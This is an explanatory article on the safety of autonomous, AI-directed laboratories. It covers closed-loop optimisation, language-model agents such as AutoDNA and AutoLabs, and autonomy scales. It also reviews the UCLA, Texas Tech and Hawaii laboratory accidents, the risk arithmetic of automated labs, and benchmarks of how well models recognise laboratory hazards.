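# Safety of autonomous laboratories and AI-directed experiments

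## How an autonomous laboratory works

An autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, is one in which software chooses experiments, runs them using robots and measuring instruments, and uses each result to pick the next experiment, with little human input. Chemists and materials scientists use such laboratories to look for better catalysts and new solids, and biologists use them to improve enzymes or work out what a gene does. Automation by itself is older and simpler. For example, a pipetting robot may fill a plate from a fixed list that a person wrote. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) says that automation becomes a self-driving laboratory only when the selection and interpretation of experiments are part of a closed loop, meaning that each result feeds the choice of the next experiment without a person in between.

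The safety question starts with the absence of a chemist at the bench. A chemist does more than move liquids. She smells a leak, notices that a flask is too warm, or stops because a label looks wrong. Little of this appears in the protocol, the ordered instructions for the experiment. When software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, such problems go unnoticed unless another device detects them.

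### One turn of the loop

A small system from 2007 shows how the loop works. Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe it in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review from the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation. The system made cadmium selenide nanoparticles by pumping solutions of cadmium oxide and selenium through a reactor on a chip. The researchers wanted a particular fluorescence, so a program reduced each measured spectrum to a single number, the "dissatisfaction coefficient", which the software was designed to minimise. The software could change the flow rates and the temperature. These variables, with the range allowed for each, form the search space. An algorithm chose a setting, the pumps and heater applied it, and a detector measured the fluorescence of the product. The program then calculated the new coefficient, and the algorithm chose the next setting.

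That machine needs almost no protocol, because a few numbers describe the whole experiment. In a larger laboratory, a person or a program has to turn an instruction such as "Test this catalyst at 60 degrees" into a long series of commands to fetch a vial, uncap it, draw up a volume, heat, wait and carry the product to an instrument. Measurement can also take several operations, since many samples need preparation before an instrument can read them.

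Software of any size in such a loop optimizes only the score it is given. A dissatisfaction coefficient, for example, does not account for rising pressure or the toxicity of cadmium. Limits on pressure and toxic materials have to come from the people who define the search space or from devices outside the loop.

### Choosing the next experiment

Experiments take time and material, so the software cannot try every combination. Bayesian optimization, a standard way to find good settings in few trials, combines a statistical model with a rule for choosing the next experiment. For any untried setting *x*, the model gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*), which is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. One common rule picks the setting with the highest value of μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), where κ is a number that researchers fix in advance. For example, the model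 might predict a yield of 70% at 60 °C, give or take 2 points, and 62% at 85 °C, give or take 12. With κ = 1, the two temperatures score 72 and 74, so the robot tests 85 °C next despite the lower predicted yield, whereas with κ = 0.5 they score 71 and 68, so it tests 60 °C. After the run, the software updates the model with the new measurement, which reduces the uncertainty around that temperature, and repeats the calculation.

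By design, the rule therefore sends the robot to conditions on which the model has little data. This is how the method makes discoveries, but it also makes the edges of the search space important for safety. A reaction that is safe at 60 °C may not be safe at 85 °C, and the system detects the difference by running the reaction.

A language-model agent is a language model that plans steps and calls tools, including laboratory instruments. The optimizer searches only the variables and ranges it is given, whereas an agent can read papers, suggest new variables, look up an instrument's manual and write the code that drives it. Ginkgo Bioworks's *What is an autonomous lab?* describes the aim as a laboratory that scientists can program by stating what they want to learn, without specifying each pipette movement. However, the agent's protocol arrives as text or code, with no uncertainty estimate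 (σ) to show which lines are guesses.

### From Adam to language models

Tobias and Wahab trace closed-loop systems to 1982, when a system separated mixtures of organic compounds, analysed the result and adjusted its own solvents to improve the separation. They also describe a 1988 system that used a robotic arm and a spectrophotometer to improve the yield of reactions between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules. King dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. Both accounts can be correct if a simple optimizing routine does not count as AI, though King is also part of this history, since his group built the two machines he places at its head.

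Adam, the earlier of these, was a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics. It represented competing hypotheses about what particular genes do in formal logic and gave each a probability. It then chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and revised the probabilities. According to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, Adam's builders described the design in 2004 and its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed its conclusions. Its successor Eve, which they reported in 2015, searched for high-scoring drug compounds rather than explanations. Eve used statistics and machine learning to choose which compounds in a library to test, instead of screening them all, and it picked out an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories.

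The University of Liverpool's 2020 mobile robot chemist was unusual because it did a researcher's physical work using the laboratory's existing instruments. The robot moved around an ordinary laboratory, dispensed solids and liquids, capped vials and operated the equipment. In 8 days it ran 688 experiments and found better photocatalysts for making hydrogen from water. A Bayesian optimizer chose the experiments in batches. Tobias and Wahab note that the optimizer had no model of chemical theory, so it relied only on the measurements.

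Laboratories began using language models around 2023, when systems such as Coscientist and ChemCrow connected the models to chemical software and, in Coscientist's case, to instruments. According to the introduction to *AutoLabs*, a paper on agents for chemical experiments, Coscientist's planner broke a synthesis goal into steps, retrieved the hardware documentation and sent commands to liquid-handling robots. Later systems repeated the experimental cycle several times. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reports that an agent-run facility improved a DNA-copying enzyme over three autonomous rounds, producing a variant with a sequencing error rate 37% lower than that of a commercial enzyme.

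### AutoDNA, a worked example

A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has built one of the most complete of these systems, AutoDNA, which makes, copies and reads DNA. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. The team's earlier preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes in detail how the system works. A user types a request in ordinary language. Four of the six language-model agents plan the experiment. They draft the procedure, search the literature, track the reagents in stock and suggest improvements. The other two write the control code, schedule the instruments, run the experiment and report back.

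AutoDNA first divides each machine's operations into small functions described in plain words, which the team calls atomic services, so the agents do not handle the instruments' own command languages. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools DNA samples, has one service for setting the temperature and another for starting. Without these descriptions, the coding agent produced only abstract pseudocode that no machine could execute.

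The team's clearest demonstration of a closed loop was the synthesis of DNA with an enzyme that adds one letter at a time. The user asked for the highest yield in the shortest time. The agents found two candidate washing liquids in the literature, tried both and kept the better one. The yield was still too low, and they proposed that the enzyme was working inefficiently. They added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, its cobalt cofactor and the DNA building blocks, which brought the yield above 98% per step. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. On an eight-letter test sequence, the yield averaged 97.7% per step, close to what human experts had published. Because losses compound, about 83% of strands would complete all eight steps at that rate.

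Two smaller episodes, in a simple genetic test, bear more directly on safety. The coding agent added a command to close the tube lids during incubation, which the test needs but the request had not mentioned. It also left out a reagent transfer, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells, but it caught the omission itself when it checked its code against the instrument descriptions. Heating empty wells is harmless, but leaving out a transfer might not be in a procedure where one liquid dilutes or cools another.

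In its longest run, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back. Wu and colleagues report that the run lasted 162.9 hours, used 25 instruments and took 9,365 hardware steps, roughly one a minute for almost a week, with no manual work except topping up reagents. All 78 DNA strands were readable and the data came back intact. A Japanese news article, *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), gives a count of 11,382 operations for the published version. All these figures come from the developers. The run showed endurance more than independent judgement, because the agents took the synthesis procedure from an archive of their earlier work and did not have to improve it.

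### Levels of autonomy

Researchers grade such systems on a scale that they borrowed from self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab set it out in five levels.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with defined tasks | Liquid-handling robots |
| 2 | Takes over at least one intellectual step, such as drafting a protocol | Aquarium, a workflow planner |
| 3 | Runs cycles and learns from them; people step in for anomalies | Liverpool's mobile robot chemist |
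| 4 | Also writes protocols and revises the hypotheses that people gave it | Adam, Eve |
| 5 | Does the whole of the research from a high-level goal | None as of July 2025 |

A second scheme scores hardware and software separately, each from 0 to 3, because a single score doesn't distinguish automated physical work from automated decision-making. On the hardware axis, 0 is manual work, 1 is a single automated task, 2 is an automated workflow, and 3 is a laboratory that people only restock, reset and maintain. On the software axis, people choose everything at 0, the computer selects experiments for one cycle at 1 and through repeated cycles at 2, and at 3 it also defines the search space. A system needs at least 2 on both axes to reach Level 4 overall, and 3 on both to reach Level 5.

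Real systems are often more automated in software than in hardware, or the reverse. In a 2022 project on a widely used carbon–carbon coupling reaction, a machine-learning model guided the search for better conditions while people dispensed the liquids, loaded the vials and analysed the products. By contrast, three robots in a Liverpool system for solid-state chemistry grew crystals, prepared them and took X-ray measurements, but they completed only one cycle, as a proof of principle. Tobias and Wahab think the software axis matters more for science, because laboratory robots almost never do anything a human worker could not. For safety, the hardware axis matters at least as much, because it determines whether anyone is in the room.

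AutoDNA shows the limits of these grades. Wu and colleagues say that their agents construct the search space themselves and that people only restock supplies. Taken literally, this description scores 3 on both axes, which makes AutoDNA Level 5, the "AI researcher" that Tobias and Wahab had not found anywhere. Yet 中村 points out that the demonstration covers particular experiments on equipment that people had prepared, and the scale does not measure the range of experiments a system can do. Ginkgo Bioworks has a rival scale with six levels, so a claim of "Level 4" means little unless it names the scale.

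A laboratory's autonomy level does not measure how dangerous it is. Safety specialists distinguish a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, from a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A litre of ether is the same hazard in any building, but the risk is small while it stands in a ventilated cabinet and much larger if a robot heats it at night beside a motor that sparks. A Level 4 laboratory that mixes food dyes carries less risk than a Level 1 robot that handles ether badly.

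Safety also differs from security. Safety concerns unintended harm, such as from a wrong temperature in a protocol, while security concerns deliberate harm, such as from an intruder who changes that temperature over the network. Either may make a flask boil over. A check on the temperature itself could prevent both, but a better password would not prevent the honest mistake.

### Who runs them in late 2026

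A small group of universities, public institutes and companies runs autonomous laboratories. A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run for materials research, is one of only a few such sites, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* In July 2026 the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science opened what Lin (2026), in *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai*, calls the country's first laboratory able to do research without human operators. That claim seems at odds with AutoDNA, which Wu and colleagues had described in the same city a year earlier. Lin's article also appeared before the results of the laboratory's five-day trial.

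Ginkgo Bioworks runs a commercial autonomous laboratory in Boston. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) describes one-armed machines in glass cases, a track that carries dishes, some containing live cells, between the machines, and a screen showing the day's schedule. The lab's work includes pharmaceutical, agricultural and government contracts.

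Ginkgo's site also serves as a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory whose customers submit experiments over the internet. The customer may be a language model. In *Using a GPT 5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost*, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the site to make protein more cheaply. A bench scientist knows what an experiment is for and also sees it run. In a cloud laboratory, the customer knows the purpose but never sees the bench, and the operator who does see it may know little about the purpose. A warning sign can therefore reach the party less able to interpret it.

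People still do plenty of manual work, including restocking AutoDNA and maintaining its instruments. R&D World reports that in the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's staff prepared reagents, loaded consumables and improved two of the biological ingredients partway through. They also corrected the concentrations of the stock solutions when early plates gave erratic readings.

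## What laboratory accidents show and how automation changes the risk

The best evidence of how experiments injure people comes from a few accidents in university laboratories that investigators have reconstructed in detail. None involved a robot, but they help in judging autonomous laboratories because automation would have prevented some of the failures but not others. In some cases it would also have removed the person who noticed that something was wrong.

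### The UCLA fire, 2008

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. Her notebook shows that she planned to react it with vinyl bromide as the first step of a longer synthesis, according to Kemsley's *Learning From UCLA*. The magazine Safety+Health reports that the plunger came loose and the chemical ignited, setting her synthetic sweater on fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. She suffered second- and third-degree burns over 43% of her body and died 18 days later.

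California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, concluded that Sangji had not been properly trained. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State fines UCLA in fatal lab fire*, the university's own inspectors had found people working without lab coats in the laboratory two months earlier, and the university had not corrected the problem. The regulator fined UCLA nearly $32,000 but found no wilful violation. A later criminal investigation was much harsher, though it differed more over blame than over what happened in the lab. According to the Los Angeles Times (2012), its report said that UCLA had "wholly neglected its legal obligations" and that Sangji's professor was personally responsible. University officials called the resulting charges unwarranted.

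Automation would help most in an accident like this one. If a pump moves the liquid inside a box filled with inert gas, a leak does not reach anyone's clothes, and the program repeats the transfer the same way every time. But the reagent is still just as flammable, a plunger can slip out of a motor-driven syringe, and someone still has to connect the bottle. If a seal fails at night, the fire may spread to solvents and plastic parts before anybody arrives.

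### The Texas Tech explosion, 2010

The accident at Texas Tech University began with a decision to make a much larger batch of an explosive compound. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*. A fifth-year graduate student and a first-year student he was mentoring were making a new derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate for a project on detecting explosives. They had been making 50 to 300 milligrams at a time. Each drop-hammer test, which shows how easily a blow sets off a substance, used 15 to 20 milligrams, and they needed several. Because they needed more material and worried that their batches would differ from one another, they decided to make about 10 grams in one batch.

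The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth. None of the students the board interviewed knew that the limit was strict, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was acceptable. The planned batch was 100 times the professors' limit.

On 7 January 2010, the senior student put about half of the batch in a mortar, added hexane and broke up the clumps with a pestle. Small amounts of the compound had not exploded on impact when wet, and the students assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the powder once more, and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured one eye.

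The board explained the accident with psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. At Texas Tech, no rule required the students to consult a professor before making a larger batch. University inspectors could report violations but could not close a laboratory, and the government department that paid for the work had set no safety terms specific to explosives. About three years earlier, another student in the same research groups had confused units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor discovered this by asking at a group meeting how much she had made, and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student injured in the 2010 explosion had been at that meeting. Nobody reported the episode outside the groups.

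If a robot had stirred the powder behind a blast shield, the student would not have lost his fingers. But automation would not have changed the decision to make 10 grams. An optimizer or a language-model agent could easily reach the same decision, because one large batch saves repeated work and removes variation between batches. The student had also prepared much as an agent would, by reading papers on similar compounds.

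Machines are good at enforcing limits that people give them. A dispensing robot with a 100-milligram cap would have blocked the order, but at Texas Tech nobody had written the cap down. Without a cap, the robot would dispense 30 grams like any other amount. A closed loop also removes the group meeting between one result and the next experiment, which is where the professor asked his question.

After the accident, a board of explosives experts recommended a maximum of 500 milligrams for all the universities in the project, based on a US Navy guideline that this amount can injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors found that risk too high and chose 50 milligrams. Both groups had to judge how much harm to accept, and software cannot derive that judgement from a score for yield or speed.

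### The University of Hawaii explosion, 2016

The Hawaii laboratory grew bacteria that feed on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide and produce a raw material for bioplastics. According to the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016), an automatic feedback system topped up the gas in the bioreactor as the bacteria consumed it. Most experiments ran for three to five days and one ran for twelve, all unattended after hours.

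The laboratory had previously fed the three gases from separate cylinders, so they mixed only briefly on their way to the bacteria. To simplify the supply, the team began premixing them in a 50-litre steel tank. The manufacturer sold the tank for dry air only and warned against using it for flammable gases. Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, filled the tank eleven times in February and March 2016, each time with an explosive mixture. The investigators found no reply to an email she had sent her supervisor months earlier, asking whether the oxygen had to stay below the explosion limit and whether a mixture that was safe on a small scale would be safe on a larger one.

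Two warnings came before the accident. Ekins-Coward reported getting electric shocks when she touched the tank, which was not earthed. Then, on 15 March, she pressed the button of a digital pressure gauge on a smaller vessel that held the same kind of mixture, heard a crack, and found the dishes inside singed and broken. Her supervisor advised her to stop using that vessel, but work continued with the large tank, which had the same model of gauge. The next day she pressed the button on the tank's gauge and the tank exploded. She lost an arm, and the blast damaged neighbouring laboratories and hallways.

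The investigators disagreed about what caused the spark. Chemistry World reported that the fire department suspected the gauge, which was not suitable for flammable gases. The UC Center's team tested an identical tank and gauge, could not reproduce a stray current, and concluded that static electricity was the likely cause. The team inferred this by elimination, since the explosion destroyed the original equipment. The remedy is the same in either case, because hydrogen ignites with so little energy (0.02 millijoules under ideal conditions) that the team advised laboratories not to store such mixtures at all.

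The explosion happened during a manual step in a partly automatic process. The feedback system supplied the bacteria with gas even when nobody was there, but a person still had to refill the tank, the most dangerous object in the room, by hand. People also restock AutoDNA and Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, so someone could be injured there in the same way even if the automated steps worked perfectly.

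The team also monitored the wrong limit. The researchers thought the tank was safe because its pressure, at most 117 pounds per square inch, never reached its rated maximum of 140. An automatic check against that limit would have approved all eleven fillings. But the team was adjusting the gases to help the bacteria grow, and the share of oxygen rose from about 20% in the second experiment to 38% in the last filling they analysed. The final filling had the highest pressure. More oxygen and higher pressure both make hydrogen easier to ignite. Scoring an optimizer on growth would have favored the same changes, and the optimizer would not have had the electric shocks as a warning.

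Having people present was not enough to prevent the accident either. According to a second volume of the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's report, a university inspector visited the laboratory in January 2016, when the tank was already there, and recorded only paperwork problems. A pressure sensor would probably have registered the sudden drop in the small vessel on 15 March, as Ekins-Coward did, but someone would still have needed the authority and understanding to stop work on the large tank.

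### How little the statistics show

These three cases are well known because the injuries were severe and investigators wrote long reports, but they are little help in estimating how often accidents happen. According to Chemistry World's *What we need to know to make our labs safer*, chemists do not know how big the problem is in academic laboratories. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university incidents between 2001 and its 2011 report, and noted that the country had no national system for reporting them. Among about 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in academic laboratories, that count would be one incident a year for every 9,000 people.

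The true rate must be higher, since universities do not report everything. The Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported* describes a serious accident 13 months before Sangji's that the university did not report to the state regulator. Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $23,900 for it more than two years later. Near misses are recorded even less often, as with the 30 grams at Texas Tech.

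Interviews can recover some near misses. Akitsu and Nakane (2024), in *Cases of near misses in chemical laboratories of universities and their countermeasures*, asked students in their own inorganic chemistry laboratory in Tokyo about dangerous moments during 2023. Most of the nine cases they collected involved hands, glassware and cramped space. In one, the tip of a glass pipette broke off and nearly splashed a student with a hazardous solution. In another, somebody tripped over the cord of a hot oil bath. A laboratory without people at the bench would avoid most of these near misses. None of the nine involved too large a quantity or a hazard that nobody had assessed, but students are unlikely to describe a danger they never recognised. The sample is also tiny, and the students were talking to their own teachers.

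Researchers' attitudes to risk make under-reporting worse. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety, citing a 2016 comparison of academic, government and industry researchers, says many do not see work with highly hazardous substances as high-risk. People who think an experiment is ordinary are less likely to record a near miss.

The literature on self-driving laboratories deals mostly with accidents that might happen. In 2025, Tobias and Wahab still treated risk assessment as something to do before such laboratories spread. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that an agent that trusts a poor prediction can waste hours of robot time or trigger hazardous conditions. Developers mention some faults when explaining how their systems work, such as a reagent transfer that AutoDNA's agent left out and then restored, or the erratic plates in Ginkgo's work with GPT-5. These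 anecdotes cannot show how often faults go uncaught.

### More runs, fewer people

Automation can make accidents more frequent and injuries rarer at the same time. Suppose a laboratory does *N* runs a year, each with a chance *p* of an accident, and a person is close enough to be hurt in a share *e* of accidents. The laboratory should then expect *Np* accidents a year, *Npe* of them with someone exposed. If automation raises *N* and lowers *e* by a larger factor, while *p* stays the same, there will be more accidents but fewer that expose anyone.

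| | Runs a year (*N*) | Accidents per run (*p*) | Accidents a year (*Np*) | Person nearby (*e*) | Accidents a year with someone exposed (*Npe*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Automated | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

An automated run is one-fifth as likely to have an accident as a manual one, but the laboratory does twenty times as many runs, so accidents rise from 0.5 to 2 a year. Keeping the total at 0.5 would require an accident rate of 1 in 40,000 runs. The number of accidents that expose someone still falls by a factor of five.

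That last result assumes that accidents are no more likely in the 5% of runs when a person is nearby than in the others, which the Hawaii explosion calls into question. People enter an automated laboratory to refill tanks, clear blockages and repair machines, and these are often the riskiest moments. If a quarter of the accidents happened during such visits, the automated laboratory would expose someone to an accident 0.5 times a year, the same as the manual one. If half did, the figure would be 1, twice the manual rate. People in adjoining rooms should also be counted as nearby.

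The calculation also treats all accidents as equal. A robot may spill millionths of a litre without consequence, whereas a fire in an empty building can grow until an alarm brings someone. Damage without injury can still be expensive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board mentions a 2010 fire at Southern Illinois University that cost about $1 million.

An operator who claims an accident rate of 1 in 10,000 runs needs many runs to prove it. If *p* is the true rate, the chance of no accident in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% only after about 30,000 runs. Liverpool's mobile robot did 688 experiments in 8 days, and at that pace it would need almost a year to do 30,000 without an accident. Even then, the result would apply only to experiments like those it had run.

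### The comparison with driverless cars

The preprint *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares the development of these laboratories with that of driverless cars and other autonomous technologies, focusing on safety. It argues that safeguards become essential as the laboratories handle a wider range of chemical processes, and that possible accidents range from near misses to catastrophic failures.

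Accident rates are harder to interpret for laboratories than for cars. A car company can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven, and although miles differ, the rate is still meaningful over a large total. A laboratory can count its runs, but a run may be anything from mixing food dyes to handling tert-butyllithium. A single rate would hide that difference in hazard, so operators would have to count accidents separately for each kind of chemistry.

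Laboratories could also borrow a method from driverless cars to limit the risk before good statistics exist. Developers restrict a driverless car to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as certain streets in dry weather. A laboratory's domain could list the permitted reagents, the largest quantity of each and the mixtures that nobody may store. Such a list would have included the 100-milligram limit at Texas Tech and a ban on keeping hydrogen and oxygen in the same tank.

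A driverless car works best in conditions like those it has encountered before, whereas an optimizer is designed to pick experiments on which it has little data. The people who write a laboratory's domain therefore have to work out what could go wrong in experiments that no one has yet run, because a list of what has gone well before would not cover them. That kind of hazard review was missing at both Texas Tech and Hawaii.

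## Experimental protocols written by language models

A chemist can spot many hazards by reading a protocol before anyone starts work. At Texas Tech, the dangerous decision was the batch size, which a written protocol would have listed as 10 grams. When a language model writes the protocol, the model chooses quantities like this one.

### From request to instrument code

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States built AutoLabs, which turns a plain-English request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that fills, heats and stirs vials. In one test, the user asked for eight 10-millilitre calibration samples of naphthalene in methanol, each with between 5 and 50 milligrams of naphthalene. The robot had to cap the vials and mix them for ten minutes.

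A supervisor agent divides the job among five others. One clarifies the request with the user, one calculates amounts, one assigns chemicals to vials, and one adds operations such as heating, stirring and waiting. The last writes the procedure in a fixed format, where each line adds a chemical, sets a parameter or transfers material. The system then checks its own work for mistakes, the user chooses details such as the pipette tip, and a conventional program converts the lines into the file that drives the robot.

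*AutoLabs* uses fixed rules to convert the agents' protocol into a hardware file because a language model can make mistakes in a long file. But the rules copy whatever the agents wrote, so a wrong amount still produces a valid file. The agents receive the machine's limits, such as its vial sizes, in a prompt. *AutoLabs* acknowledges that this does not guarantee compliance, especially in long conversations, so any guarantee has to come from checks outside the model.

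The calculations have a similar weakness. Small Python functions do the arithmetic reliably, but they need each chemical's molecular weight and density. According to one part of the paper, the molecular weights come from PubChem, a public chemical database, but according to the methods section, a language model supplies both values. If the model gets a density wrong, the volume will be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

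### Coscientist, ChemCrow and what followed

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) describes an early version of Coscientist. When asked to colour every other line of a plate, the system wrote mostly accurate protocols for a liquid-handling robot. It also used a spectrophotometer to identify colours. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2025), a review updated to September 2026, classifies both Coscientist and its contemporary ChemCrow as tool-augmented agents, a more modest category than autonomous laboratories.

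Many early failures were obvious. *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023) reports that some scripts succeeded and others stopped because of syntax errors, missing files or malformed protocols. Such failures waste time but are fairly safe, because a script that does not parse never moves any liquid. Later systems addressed these failures. According to the survey *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), CLAIRify focused on writing valid programs in a specialised robot language, and ORGANA added cameras and coordinated several robots. By March 2026, *AgentChemist* (2026) had reported titrations and solid weighing with up to eight hours of operation without human intervention.

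As the code improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will be in protocols that run. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a good result should be credited to the whole system, including its optimizers, conventional software and instruments, unless researchers test the parts separately. A safe run may therefore be weak evidence of the language model's safety, since another component may have prevented an accident.

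### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What happens if nobody catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or unit | Treating a 1% solution as the pure substance | The robot dispenses the wrong volume |
| Missing or misordered step | Leaving out the cooling after a reaction | The remaining commands run as normal |
| Impossible command | Adding more liquid than a vial holds | The software rejects it if it has the vial's size; otherwise the vial overflows |
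| Missing hazard warning | Not mentioning harmful vapour from a heated solvent | The protocol runs as written and exposes whoever is nearby |

AutoLabs made the first of these errors in a test on battery electrolytes. The request specified a 1% stock solution of ethylene carbonate, but the agents without a reasoning model calculated the volume as if the stock were pure. A 500-microlitre sample at 0.2% needs 1 microlitre of ethylene carbonate, which is 100 microlitres of stock. Adding only 1 microlitre of stock gives one-hundredth of the intended concentration. This error only spoils a sample, but the opposite mistake with a corrosive or reactive chemical would add a hundred times too much.

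Giving the agent a calculator does not remove this risk. In another test, the agent had a function for calculating the concentration of a percentage solution, but it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the function returned the wrong concentration.

Errors can also lie in how steps relate to each other. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests models on 2,000 biology protocols with deliberate errors, 500 of each of four types: a replaced reagent or parameter, a missing critical step, an inconsistency between two steps, or an ambiguous instruction. Its developers kept the altered protocols locally plausible, so a reader who checks one line at a time could miss the problem. They also collected real mistakes from protocols by teams in iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology, and had experts correct them.

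### Do the models recognise hazards?

A model has to recognise a hazard before it can warn about it. In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. On the 632 questions without images, GPT-4o scored highest at 86.55%, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the models with public weights at 84.49%. Random guessing would score 25%.

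The scenarios came with 3,128 open-ended questions of two types. In one, the researchers described a specific unsafe action and asked what would follow, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 85.85%. In the other, they described a laboratory at work and asked for its hazards, and the best model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 67.85%. The models did better when the question identified the dangerous action. A request for a protocol doesn't identify that action, so the lower scores are more relevant to protocol writing.

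The gaps were largest in the areas that matter most for running an experiment. The models averaged 70.31% on the most common hazards, but 56.35% on the most likely incidents and 52.91% on improper operation. In one scenario, students heated flammable solvents in open containers. GPT-4o mentioned the risk of fire several times, but not burns from hot containers or the effects of breathing the vapour.

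Two features of the test may have distorted the ranking. A second model, o3-mini, scored each answer by the share of expected hazards it covered, so longer lists had an advantage. GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-4o disappeared when Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards at three, five or ten. GPT-4o also drafted the text-only questions, which may have favored it even though experts checked them all.

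Giving the models more information did not reliably help. ChemCrow's tools slightly lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions and slightly raised them on the scenarios. Adding extracts from authoritative safety documents made GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 less accurate, perhaps because the general advice led them to overlook details of the case. Training a small model on part of the benchmark raised its scores by 5 to 10%, but the researchers did not try this with large models.

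All 19 models date from early 2025 or before. A newer test, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), adds images and more recent models. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrist recorded scenes at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The researchers used these scenes and US workplace safety rules to build 164 tasks, and graded each by difficulty and danger. The model should stop and alert someone if the hazard is moderate, and refuse the task if it is severe. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions, then open-ended ones that asked them to list unsafe factors, explain the danger and plan what to do. The safety score averages the results on these open-ended questions.

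| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score (%) | Accuracy on the more dangerous tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |

Across the models in the main results, the safety score averaged 32.0 percentage points below the multiple-choice score. The abstract presents this as a drop from general questions to professional laboratory settings, but the multiple-choice questions also concern laboratory safety, so the main change is from choosing an answer to producing one. Stricter marking could explain part of the drop, since the open part penalises incomplete lists. But the trained people faced the same marking and lost only 4.7 points, so most of the gap reflects the models' own weakness.

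GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of the riskier tasks, compared with 5.5% for people. The models also tended to overlook transparent glassware. In a separate test on GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, removing the explicit safety rules from the prompt made the safety results much worse. Adding safety documents in LabSafety Bench gave poor results, possibly because loosely related extracts distract models while rules written for the task help them.

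### Biology protocols

Most biology benchmarks test whether a protocol will work, not whether it is safe. In BioLP-bench (2024), a model must find a planted mistake that would make an experiment fail, while ignoring harmless changes. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four openly available models found 12.5% to 25.0% of the mistakes, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b finding the most. These were not the strongest models of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

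In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on 149 tasks based on real changes that scientists had made to published protocols. The researchers work at Benchling, a company whose software biologists use to record experiments. Each task gives the model a protocol and a scientist's question, and the answer earns points both for the change itself and for dealing with its consequences in later steps. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. When the researchers counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, the strongest model still missed about a quarter of the points. Achieving that result in practice would require someone who could recognise the best attempt.

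These scores probably understate how well the models do on everyday work, because the researchers chose difficult tasks and the models could not ask questions. The paper gives no score for human experts, so 59.2% might be close to a good biologist's result or far below it. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers and was also one of the nine models tested. The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse where the answer depended on a practitioner's sense of the best approach. Scientists also use that tacit knowledge to notice when a procedure looks wrong.

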